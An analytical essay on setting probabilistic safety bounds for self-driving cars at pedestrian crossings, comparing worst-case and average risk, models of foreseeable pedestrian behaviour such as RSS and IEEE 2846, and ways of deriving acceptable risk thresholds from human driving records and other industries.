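Suppose the data support these ranges: 75% to 95% of pedestrians wait, 5% to 20% walk, and up to 5% hesitate. The worst mix starts with each response at the bottom of its range and assigns the remaining 20% to the most dangerous response first. Hesitation takes 5% and walking takes the other 15%, so the mix is 75% waiting, 20% walking and 5% hesitating. The average is about 0.53 in a million, just over a fifth of θ, so the car passes. Suilen and colleagues describe this method for models that give each probability a range.

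Another kind of set starts from a best estimate and allows a limited total error. If the estimate is the usual shares, the worst error shifts people from waiting to hesitating. The car still meets the limit until about 25 in every 100 pedestrians have shifted this way. A regulator can use that figure to see how wrong the maker could be about pedestrians before the guarantee fails, which an average alone does not show.

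A set with a single mix gives the average-case bound, and a set with every possible mix gives the worst-case bound, because it includes the worst mix, in which everybody hesitates. A bound between these extremes is only as good as the reasons for the ranges, so the 5% has to be justified.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same idea to confidence in a car's failure rate. They take every prior belief about the rate that fits a few stated constraints, such as 80% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, and report the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives after a clean driving record.

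### Adding up exposure

If the bound holds at every crossing, whatever happened at earlier ones, then over n crossings:

Pr(at least one close encounter) ≤ 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ nθ

The middle expression comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each crossing safely. The simpler nθ is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. It holds even if the crossings affect one another. For a car that meets 20 crossings an hour and drives ten hours a day, the figures are:

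| Exposure | Crossings (n) | nθ | 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car, one hour | 20 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| One car, one year | 73,000 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 cars, one day | 200,000 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 cars, one week | 1.4 million | 3.5 | 0.97 |

The union bound, nθ, is close when it is small and useless as a probability once it passes 1. But nθ also limits the expected number of crossings with a close encounter, so a value of 3.5 still means that at most 3.5 such crossings are expected.

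As a fleet grows, the same θ allows more close encounters in total. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has about 4,000 cars and aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If those cars drove like the ones in the example, the same θ would allow up to two close encounters a day now and ten a day then. Keeping the daily limit at two would mean cutting θ to 0.5 in a million.

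These totals are limits rather than forecasts. With the usual shares of pedestrians, a fleet of 1,000 cars like the one in the example would have one close encounter about every 173 days. If every pedestrian hesitated, the fleet would have two a day.

The totals also don't show whether close encounters are spread out or clustered. Suppose a software fault made every car in the fleet fail at every crossing on one day in 400,000. On a day picked at random, each crossing would still have a failure chance of 2.5 in a million, equal to θ. Nearly every day would pass without a close encounter, but on the day of the fault the fleet of 1,000 cars would have 200,000. A regulator worried about such days would need a separate limit on them.

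### Which form to use

He and colleagues favour averages mainly because they are feasible. They argue that proving a car safe in every scenario takes too much computation, and that nobody has yet shown a car to be free of crashes in real traffic. These objections are strongest against a guarantee of no failures, f(s) = 0 for every s. A worst-case bound is less demanding because it allows failures under each response as long as their probability stays within θ.

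Their other objection does carry over to worst-case bounds. To cover every corner case, a proof usually relies on simplified models that treat some safe situations as unsafe. The resulting limit can be so high that it means little. He and colleagues make this criticism of the methods that Dalrymple and colleagues survey.

Averages are open to Dalrymple and colleagues' objection that people may change how they behave around automated cars after the tests, so even a precise average can be out of date. This objection seems right, as does the criticism that a worst-case proof can be true but too loose to use.

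He and colleagues also propose a hybrid approach, in which a maker proves that the car never fails within some region of scenarios and bounds the average outside it. At the crossing, a maker might prove that the car is always safe around pedestrians who wait. That would cut the average from 2.9 to 2.0 in 100 million but leave the risk to hesitating pedestrians unchanged.

Relying on a worst-case bound alone can also lead to choosing the wrong car. Suppose a second car has a 2 in a million chance of a close encounter whatever the pedestrian does. It passes the worst-case bound, which the first car fails, but with the usual shares of pedestrian responses it would have about 69 times as many close encounters as the first. This concern is plausible because Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous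 behaviour beforehand.

The average has the opposite fault of being unfair to individuals. Someone who hesitates at every crossing, perhaps because they walk with a frame, faces about 350 times the average risk from the first car. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points to this kind of transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, and its possible safety constraints include limits on both individual and net risk.

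Setting both is probably sensible. Liu and colleagues do something close to this, although two of them, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, also worked on the paper that argues for averages. The group's competency test covers the full range of feasible cases in each scenario, regardless of how common they are, and the car must avoid a collision in every case the testers try. The testers then assume that it would probably pass similar cases too. A separate test estimates the crash rate in simulated ordinary traffic.

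*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system showed 6 of 14 competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The two tests agreed, but developers can start with the eight missing competencies, which a crash rate alone would not identify.

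At the crossing, a regulator could require both an average below 1 in 10 million and a worst case of at most 2.5 in a million. Both cars would fail. The first car's maker could pass by improving how the car handles hesitation, while the second car's maker would have to make it at least 20 times safer around the pedestrians it meets every day.

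## Deciding which human responses the bound must cover

No moving car can meet a worst-case bound that covers a pedestrian leaping out just in front of the bumper. A manufacturer therefore needs a rule for which human responses to exclude. The rule can be based on what people are physically able to do, what a careful driver would expect, or how often a behavior occurs in recorded traffic.

### The leap in front of the bumper

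A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 0.5v + v²/14 metres to stop from v metres per second. That is 12.1 metres at 10 metres per second, 4.3 metres at 5 and 0.57 metres at 1. Even at 1 metre per second, slower than most people walk, the car would hit somebody who jumped out 30 centimetres ahead.

A pedestrian standing further from the car's path gives it more time. Suppose they need t seconds to reach the path. If they set off while the car is still more than its stopping distance away, it can stop. If the car is closer than that, it can carry on and pass the spot before they get there, as long as t is at least the time the car takes to cover its own stopping distance, which is 0.5 + v/14 seconds. The fastest speed at which the car never runs into the pedestrian is therefore:

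v = 14 × (t − 0.5)

If t is half a second or less, the car must already be stopped. The formula does not account for swerving, and a pedestrian could still run into the side of the car.

Robotics researchers call the extreme result the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which a robot in complex surroundings stops or makes needless manoeuvres because its planning software "decides that all forward paths are unsafe". *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) partly attributes the problem to adding up cautious predictions. Each person's possible positions cover a patch of ground, and together the patches block every route. On a street seven metres wide, with a pedestrian on each kerb who might run at 5 metres a second, the two patches meet in the middle after 0.7 seconds.

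According to the 2018 paper, a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where everyone will walk, unless its software also models how people and robots make room for each other. Pedestrians often step aside for someone who keeps moving, so a robot that waits for a gap may never get one.

Caution also hurts performance well before the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* describes a self-driving car creeping across an intersection as a milder case of the same problem. It cites one experiment in which a robot's performance fell threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze outright only once the density reached 0.55.

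### Physical limits

The most cautious rule excludes only responses that are physically impossible for a person. An engineer assumes a top speed and an acceleration, then calculates everywhere a person could get to in the time available, which is called the reachable set. This approach is attractive because nobody has to guess a pedestrian's intentions or decide who would be at fault. Engineers also use reachable sets as a method of proof.

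A bound that covers the fastest runners would make cars drive very slowly near places where a pedestrian might appear. An overview by IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional body, lists published pedestrian speeds of up to 12.4 metres a second. Even at 10 metres a second, a runner covers five metres in half a second, so by the formula above a car would have to stand still whenever a possible runner was within five metres of its path. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* reports a similar result for running speeds at the limit of human ability. A car would have to drive slower than 1 metre a second even five metres away from a row of parked cars, which the company called "too defensive".

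Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, simulated the problem for pedestrians hidden from the car. Their vehicle drove down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and passed 32.5 centimetres from three parked recreational vehicles, any of which could have hidden a child. The moderate assumptions were a pedestrian who walks out at 1.6 metres a second, a one-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. The extreme assumptions were a pedestrian who sprints, a slow reaction and black ice.

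| | Hidden people ignored | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest calculated speed limit | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The moderate assumptions already slow the vehicle to less than walking pace at each parked vehicle, but they do not cover every risk. Graubohm and colleagues note that children can run faster than 1.6 metres a second, ride bicycles into the road or jump out of a parked vehicle. But the street was a deliberately hard case. With lower parked cars, a roof-mounted sensor might see over them, and with more room to the side, the calculated limit would hardly matter.

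Physical limits therefore suit roads where people are far from traffic. Beside an occupied kerb, they leave the car with almost no useful speed.

### What a careful driver would expect

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes a less cautious approach. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye present it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They argue that a driver who allowed for the worst possible behavior from everyone could not drive at all, so a car should prepare only for the worst that others might reasonably do.

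The simplest rule sets the gap to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in that time it might still be accelerating at a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

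Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared and b_min is 7. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 + 31.5 = 41.75 metres before it stops. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it covers 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 17 metres.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap |
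|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 17 m |
| 10 m/s² | 22 m |
| No limit (it could stop dead) | 42 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which keeps this gap, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, never hits the car in front. The proof depends on b_max, the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If a maker assumes 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a car following at 17 metres is five metres too close. A high b_max makes the proof apply to more real cases but requires gaps that would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. According to IEEE's overview, German rules already allow automated vehicles to assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

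For pedestrians, the rules depend on who has priority. On a residential street the pedestrian has it, and might set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which someone standing in the road accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, then slows down at the same rate. The person covers 25 centimetres in each phase, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres. This distance is enough only if the pedestrian stops too, since someone who kept walking would leave the circle.

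At a zebra crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may approach at normal speed, assuming the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If they step out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If they step out later than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS. The set of responses covered by the crossing guarantee would exclude this late step.

RSS is less clear about a child hidden behind a parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the car to drive as if no hidden pedestrian will run out. Graubohm and colleagues report that under Mobileye's later guide, the car avoids responsibility only if it stops accelerating once the child is visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the child's. Meeting that condition could require driving below 10 km/h beside parked cars even when nobody appears. Graubohm and colleagues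 find the two positions hard to reconcile.

### IEEE 2846 and the missing numbers

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, sets out the assumptions that safety models for automated driving must make about other road users. It covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, such as driving next to a pedestrian, the standard lists the quantities for which a model must assume a limit, including the pedestrian's sideways speed and acceleration.

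The standard can cover human responses that break traffic rules. Its pedestrian-crossing scenario includes someone who walks against the signal, and its intersection scenarios include drivers who ignore the right of way.

However, the standard names the limits without giving their values. In IEEE's review of published research, pedestrians averaged 1.5 metres a second at one kind of crosswalk, while the fastest jaywalker reached 4.6 in one study and 12.4 in others. A maker could cite any of these figures. According to IEEE's *WG*, the page of the working group behind the standard, a separate guide from 2024 covers how to find and validate the values. The group also states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception and prediction.

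Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, estimated the limits of foreseeable behaviour from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video covered 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each situation, they took the highest value they observed as the limit. The highest sideways speed was 0.22 metres a second for pedestrians beside the road and 8.24 for pedestrians crossing it.

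The low figure is misleading because a pedestrian counted as "beside the road" only if their path did not cross the car's. Anyone who stepped off the kerb was in the crossing group instead, but as a car approaches, it is not yet known which group a pedestrian will end up in. At 0.22 metres a second, someone one metre from the car's path would need 4.5 seconds to reach it, and the formula would let the car pass at any legal speed.

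Taking the highest observed value has other weaknesses. The highest acceleration recorded for a crossing pedestrian was 6.45 metres per second squared, more than twice the 3.09 that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt, which suggests a tracking error. The sample is also small enough, at 1,464 crossings, that it has about an 86% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 crossings.

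The table applies the formula to several of these speeds on a street with a 50 km/h limit. It gives the fastest speed at which the car never runs into a pedestrian who sets off at the assumed speed.

| Assumed pedestrian | Speed towards the road | Car's top speed, 1 m away | Car's top speed, 3 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest seen beside the road in Aachen | 0.22 m/s | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Child in the standard European crash-avoidance test | 1.4 m/s | 11 km/h | 50 km/h |
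| Walking adult | 1.6 m/s | 6 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Young child running | 2.8 m/s | 0 | 29 km/h |
| Fastest jaywalker in one study | 4.6 m/s | 0 | 8 km/h |
| Fastest runner on IEEE's list | 12.4 m/s | 0 | 0 |

The choice of pedestrian matters more than anything in the car's software. The test child moves at 5 km/h, but Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast. A car that passes the test at 11 km/h could still hit a child running at that speed. Driving two metres further from the kerb helps in most rows of the table, and a manufacturer can do that without assuming anything about pedestrians.

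### Behaviour learned from data

The remaining approach uses recorded traffic to learn how likely each response is and leaves out the rarest. The maker chooses a small probability δ and draws a region, often called a tube, that should contain the person's path with probability 1 − δ, and the car stays out of that region.

Human responses outside the tube still happen, with probability up to δ. If a bound of θ holds for everything inside the tube, the overall chance of a close encounter could be as high as θ + δ, so δ has to be about as small as θ. With θ at 2.5 in a million per crossing, a δ of one in 1,000 would be 400 times too large.

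Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found that published methods used a δ of 0.001 or more. If a car plans ten seconds at a time, a δ of 0.001 allows a safety violation about every three hours. They put the requirement for safety-critical driving at one in 100 million or lower, and asked whether the models of the time could meet that requirement.

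They used highD, a set of drone recordings of cars on German motorways. From the first two seconds of a car's movement, each model had to predict where it would go next. Cheng and colleagues made the task easier than real driving in several ways:

- every test case had close matches in the training data, within two feet over the first two seconds;
- the model knew in advance which lane the car would end up in;
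- a prediction had to hold for only two seconds, since the software would plan again by then.

The most common model treats deviations from the expected path as a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Its predictions were reasonable for δ of 0.01 or more, but drivers left the tubes for smaller δ far more often than predicted. Combining up to four bell curves did not help. The models often misestimated the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. In one example, the tube for a δ of about one in 10 million extended into the lanes on either side, because drivers occasionally swerve. An autonomous car that had to stay out of that tube would have had trouble driving alongside anyone.

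Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which assumes no particular curve and draws a boundary that leaves a share δ of the recorded paths outside. It worked for common behaviour but failed for rare behaviour because hardly any recorded paths lay beyond the boundary. Scenario optimisation, which builds the region directly from observed cases, reached a δ of only about one in 10,000 with 40,000 similar trajectories.

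The data needed grew in proportion to 1/δ. Extending that trend to a δ of one in 100 million gave trillions of kilometres. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018, and Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars, at an assumed 300 kilometres a day each, would take over 450 years to drive one trillion.

These experiments are five years old, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about the best current predictors. The data requirement is less likely to be out of date, because a method with no other knowledge of drivers still needs about a million trajectories to capture a one-in-a-million event. But one in 100 million may be stricter than necessary, because a driver who leaves the tube hits the car only if the car is there and cannot get out of the way. Cheng and colleagues respond that safety engineers normally allow individual parts to fail more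 often by adding independent backups, but predictions of human behaviour are unlikely to be independent of one another.

They propose combining learned predictions with rules that people can be expected to obey. One such rule is that a driver who appears to give way to a merging car will not then speed up and hit it. This brings the learned approach closer to RSS and raises the same question of what to do about people who break the rules.

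### Other people's mistakes

David Manheim defended leaving other people's misconduct out of the guarantee in a 2024 post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. He argued that on a shared road, a safe driver is one who does not cause harm, since nobody can rule out being hit by a reckless driver. He proposed proving that the car's code is sound, estimating how often its sensors fail, and using simple verified code to stop the driving AI from breaking the RSS rules. Any accident would then be caused by a sensor error or by someone else. The legal system could deal with people who deliberately cause crashes.

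Pedestrians were the main point of dispute in the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. One critic, called Oliver in the replies, objected that the RSS proof assumes that pedestrians also follow RSS. Real pedestrians do not, so a car could drive recklessly near them and still comply with RSS if its assumptions about them were wrong. Oliver added that the proof describes a toy world, and that applying it to real streets is the hard part of any such guarantee.

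Manheim conceded part of this. The post had claimed that cars obeying the rules would "only have accidents" if their sensors were wrong. He changed "have" to "cause" and added an exception for pedestrians who jump into the road away from crosswalks, but he held to this narrower claim. He wrote that every road user should follow rules that minimise foreseeable dangers, including safeguards against other people's stupid or malicious actions, but that no car can be expected to handle every case of misbehaviour. He also pointed out that RSS requires cars to yield on residential streets and to brake for pedestrians who have no right of way.

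The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected more broadly that safety in an open world can't be proved, because toddlers, dogs, kangaroos and riders of newly invented vehicles all move in ways that a model may not include. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far engineers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and renamed the post.

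Manheim's distinction between causing an accident and being in one works for deciding who pays, but it works less well for a bound on how often close encounters happen. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 steps out too late for the car to stop, and the maker excludes these pedestrians from the bound because it considers them at fault. They could add as many as 10 close encounters per million crossings to the 2.5 that θ allows. The guarantee would still be true, but pedestrians could face five times the risk it seems to allow.

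The case for counting foreseeable misbehaviour is strongest for children. Graubohm and colleagues explain that German law generally lets drivers trust others to obey the rules, but only if they are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgment. A driver who sees a child at the kerb therefore cannot rely on the child to wait. It would be odd to give software more latitude than the law gives a person, so the set of responses for a crossing near a school should include a child running out against the light.

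The remaining case is a person who leaps out when no car could stop in time. The word "preventable" in the new UN rules does not by itself exclude this case, because whether a collision is preventable depends on how fast the car was going. A child who runs out from behind a van might be impossible to avoid at 50 km/h and easy to avoid at 10. Graubohm and colleagues found a version of this problem in the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles, which requires a car to avoid a crossing pedestrian only if the time to collision is above a minimum that rises with the car's speed. This reflects the physics of braking, but it also means that a faster car is required to avoid fewer collisions.

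A better test is whether the car could have avoided the response at a speed the public would accept for that street. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not settle this alone. The maker can estimate how often responses outside the set occur and publish that figure alongside θ.

### When people adapt to the car

Human responses may change once automated cars are common. If pedestrians learn that these cars always stop, more of them may step out without looking. Manheim expected some people to exploit the cars' rules, for instance by forcing them to pull over, and Dalrymple and colleagues made a similar point about human drivers.

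Some pedestrians might instead hang back when nobody is at the wheel. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Brooks describes getting out of the way of a car on a dark country road, because a pedestrian there cannot tell whether the driver has seen them. In a city, people often settle who goes first by interacting with the driver, which they could not do with a driverless car. Both predictions are plausible, but they come from reasoning about everyday situations, which does not show how large either effect would be.

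A set of human responses based on physical limits already covers pedestrians with or without new habits, because habits don't change how fast people can run. If more people stepped out, the set would stay the same, but a car would have to stop more often.

A set based on foreseeable behaviour can go out of date. Certad and colleagues measured pedestrians around ordinary traffic, and the limits they found might differ around driverless cars. Under IEEE's definition, stepping out in front of a robotaxi becomes foreseeable once it happens at a measurable rate. The maker would then have to add it to the set and slow the cars down, which would make stepping out safer and perhaps more common. If this cycle continued long enough, the freezing problem would return.

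Learned distributions are the most vulnerable to changes in human behaviour. Cheng and colleagues deliberately tested their models only on situations like those in the training data, so their results do not cover such changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why a check made with one version of the software may not hold for the next. A simulator could match reality closely for one driving policy, yet miss a crash caused when a new policy makes a rare manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If a car's own behaviour made a response ten times as common, a tube drawn for a δ of one in a million would have a δ of up to ten in a million, and calculations based on the old data would not reveal the increase.

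In a comment on Manheim's post, Dietterich recommends treating safety as something an organisation has to maintain, by watching for anomalies and near misses after a system goes into service. At the crossing, the maker could log every pedestrian who does something outside the set of covered responses, and widen the set or lower the car's speed if this happens more often.

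## Working out candidate thresholds

The usual way to set a threshold, such as 2.5 in a million per crossing, is to decide how many deaths per hour of driving the public should accept, then calculate how many close encounters that limit allows. The accepted death rate is a value judgement, and published candidates for it differ by a factor of up to 1,000. The crossing figures remain illustrative.

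### From deaths per hour to θ

Suppose a regulator accepts one death per 10 million hours of driving and gives a tenth of that to pedestrian crossings. Crossings may then cause one death per 100 million hours. If one close encounter in 5,000 kills, the car may have 5,000 close encounters in that time, or one per 20,000 hours. At 20 crossings an hour, 20,000 hours contain 400,000 crossings, so θ is one in 400,000, or 2.5 in a million. As a formula:

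θ = (R × s) / (k × n)

R is the accepted number of deaths per hour, s is the share of R given to crossings, k is the chance that a close encounter is fatal, and n is the number of crossings per hour. The table changes one input at a time and gives θ in millionths.

| Input | Starting value | θ if the input is ten times lower | θ if it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted deaths (R) | 1 per 10 million hours | 0.25 | 25 |
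| Share for crossings (s) | 1 in 10 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Chance that a close encounter kills (k) | 1 in 5,000 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Crossings per hour (n) | 20 | 25 | 0.25 |

An error in any input shifts θ by the same factor, but k is the least certain input. A manufacturer can count crossings, and R and s are choices. The earlier chain from close encounter to death gives a k of one in 200, which lowers θ to 0.1 in a million. Both values of k could be right, for different distance limits.

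Setting k or n too low is the dangerous mistake. If a maker uses a θ of 2.5 in a million but one close encounter in 500 kills, crossings alone could use up the whole allowance of one death per 10 million hours. The same happens if the car moves to a city centre where it meets 200 crossings an hour. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, who split a collision target in a similar way, make pessimistic assumptions wherever the data cannot justify better ones. That approach is sound but makes the limit much stricter, since raising both k and n tenfold cuts θ to 0.025 in a million.

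The share s divides risk between groups of people. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) counts 6,529 pedestrians among the 36,640 people killed on American roads in 2025, about 18%. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025* (2026) gives the same percentage for the European Union. Since some pedestrians die away from crossings, a tenth for crossings is not far from the present pattern. In EU towns, however, pedestrians, cyclists and riders of motorbikes and scooters make up 70% of deaths, so a car that drives only in town would probably need a larger share for crossings.

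Allocating more of the total permitted risk to crossings leaves less for other hazards. The hazards in HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) include injuries to passengers from hard braking, door mechanisms, fire and assaults on board. Basing the allocation on today's shares of risk also assumes that the current division between people in cars and people on foot is fair, which many pedestrians would dispute.

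### The human baseline

The most common starting point for R is the current safety record of human drivers. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reports a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 2026).

Converting a death rate per mile to a rate per hour requires an average speed. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) uses 27.8 miles an hour for passenger cars. At that speed, the 2025 rate is about three deaths per 10 million hours, and the crossing formula gives a θ of 7.6 in a million.

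The threshold depends on the country. The British Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* gives 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2024, when the American rate was 11.9. A car as safe as the average American driver would therefore be involved in about two and a half times as many deaths per mile as the average British driver. At the same assumed speed, the British rate gives a θ of 3.3 in a million.

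A limit based on the average driver also depends on the year. TRIP reports that the American death rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has fallen since. A limit set at the 2021 average would allow 25% more deaths than one set at the 2025 average, so a rule that refers to "the average driver" should state whether the limit will be updated as the statistics change.

### Why the average driver is a disputed yardstick

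The average for human drivers includes those who break the law. Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, points out that a car as safe as the average driver is safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one. Regulators hold taxi drivers to a higher standard than that.

Goodall estimated a better benchmark from a study that recorded over 3,500 American drivers for three years. Drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 18.7% of all driving but in only 12.3% of the 905 crashes. Driving as a whole was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to end in a crash as this "model" driving.

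| Driving | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 |
| Sober | 2,010 |
| Rested | 2,007 |
| Cautious | 1,479 |
| Attentive | 1,350 |
| Model (all of these) | 1,347 |
| With a child in the rear seat | 673 |

The model driver crashes 33% less than average, and almost all of the reduction comes from paying attention. Sobriety has little effect on these figures because few trips involve drunk drivers and most of the recorded crashes were minor. It matters more for deaths, since roughly three in ten American road deaths happen in crashes with a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Cutting the death rate by the same 33% gives a θ of about 5 in a million, but the true reduction in deaths is probably larger.

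Drivers with a child in the back crashed half as often as even the model driver, at a third of the average rate. Some of the difference may reflect when and where parents drive, but it suggests that ordinary people can drive much more safely than they usually do.

One defence of using the average is that society has already accepted the risk, since lawmakers could require speed limiters and alcohol locks in every new car but have not. Goodall answers that failing to prevent an offence is different from permitting it, because police still enforce the laws against speeding and drunk driving. This seems right for a company that designs a vehicle's behaviour in advance, because the company decides how the vehicle drives and no government decides that for each motorist.

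The average also includes roads that an automated car may never use. Over half of EU road deaths in 2024 happened on rural roads and 38% in towns. A robotaxi that stays on slow city streets would have a low death rate per mile even if its software were mediocre, so comparing it with a national average makes it look safer than it is.

Vehicles also differ in how safe they are. TRIP puts the 2024 death rate for motorcyclists at 28 per 100 million miles, compared with 0.78 for people in passenger cars, and motorcyclists accounted for 16% of traffic deaths in 2025. The average American car is also more than 12 years old. Comparing a new automated car with this mixture counts lives saved by the car's airbags and crumple zones as lives saved by its software.

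Finally, the human and automated rates have to count crashes and deaths in the same way. Goodall's rate of 2,020 crashes is nearly ten times the official American rate because it includes unreported bumps. The national death rate counts a death in a two-car crash once, against the miles of both cars. If a regulator attributes to the automated car every death in any crash it is involved in, the human rate must be calculated the same way, which would make it higher.

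A regulator could avoid much of this by using a human baseline for close encounters. Researchers could record human drivers at the same crossings and count how often they break the same distance and braking limits. If they did so ten times per million crossings, the regulator could set θ at ten per million, or at some fraction of that, without estimating k. However, software's close encounters may be more or less deadly than people's, so the regulator would still need to estimate the ratio between the two values of k.

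### Multiples of the baseline

Many proposals set the threshold as a multiple of human safety. Goodall found suggestions ranging from 20% safer than average to 100 times safer, and respondents in public surveys also tend to favour large improvements. Goodall rejects a 94% reduction in crashes as a target, because human drivers would still run into automated cars. That figure comes from the often-quoted estimate that driver error contributes to 94% of crashes, which seems to imply that software could remove the same share.

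*Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) describes a proposal by the campaign group Families for Safe Streets that automated cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across their operating domains, and never worse than them in any one domain. The long-term goal is 100 times safer. Conner compares using the average driver's record as the standard to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as wearing none.

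The second half of this rule is more useful. It works like a worst-case bound over driving conditions, so a car could not make up for dangerous nights with very safe days. The factor of ten, which gives a θ of 0.76 in a million in the crossing example, is harder to defend. It reflects a view that machines should do much better than people, but the argument gives no reason to choose ten over five or 20.

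A multiple can also hide who benefits. In Goodall's example, automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They save 900 lives overall but may still be unacceptable, which is a reason to set a separate θ for pedestrians instead of relying on one total.

### Limits borrowed from other industries

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made the best-known argument for a much stricter threshold. They put the risk of a death in human driving at one per million hours and assumed that society would accept autonomous vehicles only if the rate were 1,000 times lower, at one per billion hours. They said this figure was inspired by the death rate from air bags and by aviation standards, giving the example of a wing coming off in mid-air.

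Both ends of this range need adjusting. At the assumed speed of 30 miles an hour, one death per million hours is 3.3 per 100 million miles, about three times the actual American rate in 2015. The actual death rate for human drivers is therefore closer to 300 times the target.

The aviation figure is also narrower than suggested. Certification rules for airliners require that each failure capable of destroying the aircraft occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million hours. They attributed about a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. They then assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them.

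The allowance for a single kind of failure, such as the loss of a wing, is one in a billion, and the allowance for all the aircraft's systems combined is one in 10 million. A carmaker could reasonably apply one in a billion to a particular brake fault, but aviation practice does not support applying it to a whole car.

Comparisons with aviation also depend on the unit. In Goodall's figures for 2008 to 2017, car occupants died 280 times as often as airline passengers per mile travelled, but only 15 times as often per hour, because aircraft are fast. Bus passengers died less often per hour than airline passengers.

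Goodall considers buses the best comparison for automated vehicles, since they share the same streets and have trained drivers and regular inspections. The comparison works for passengers, who die about 19 times less often per mile in buses than in cars, but not for people outside the vehicle. Buses kill 1.6 of them per 100 million miles, compared with 0.8 for cars, and the two rates are close per hour. A threshold based on buses would therefore do little to protect pedestrians.

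Nuclear regulators and Britain's public safety regulator limit the risk to an individual rather than deaths per hour of operation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactors should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, which came to about one in two million a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

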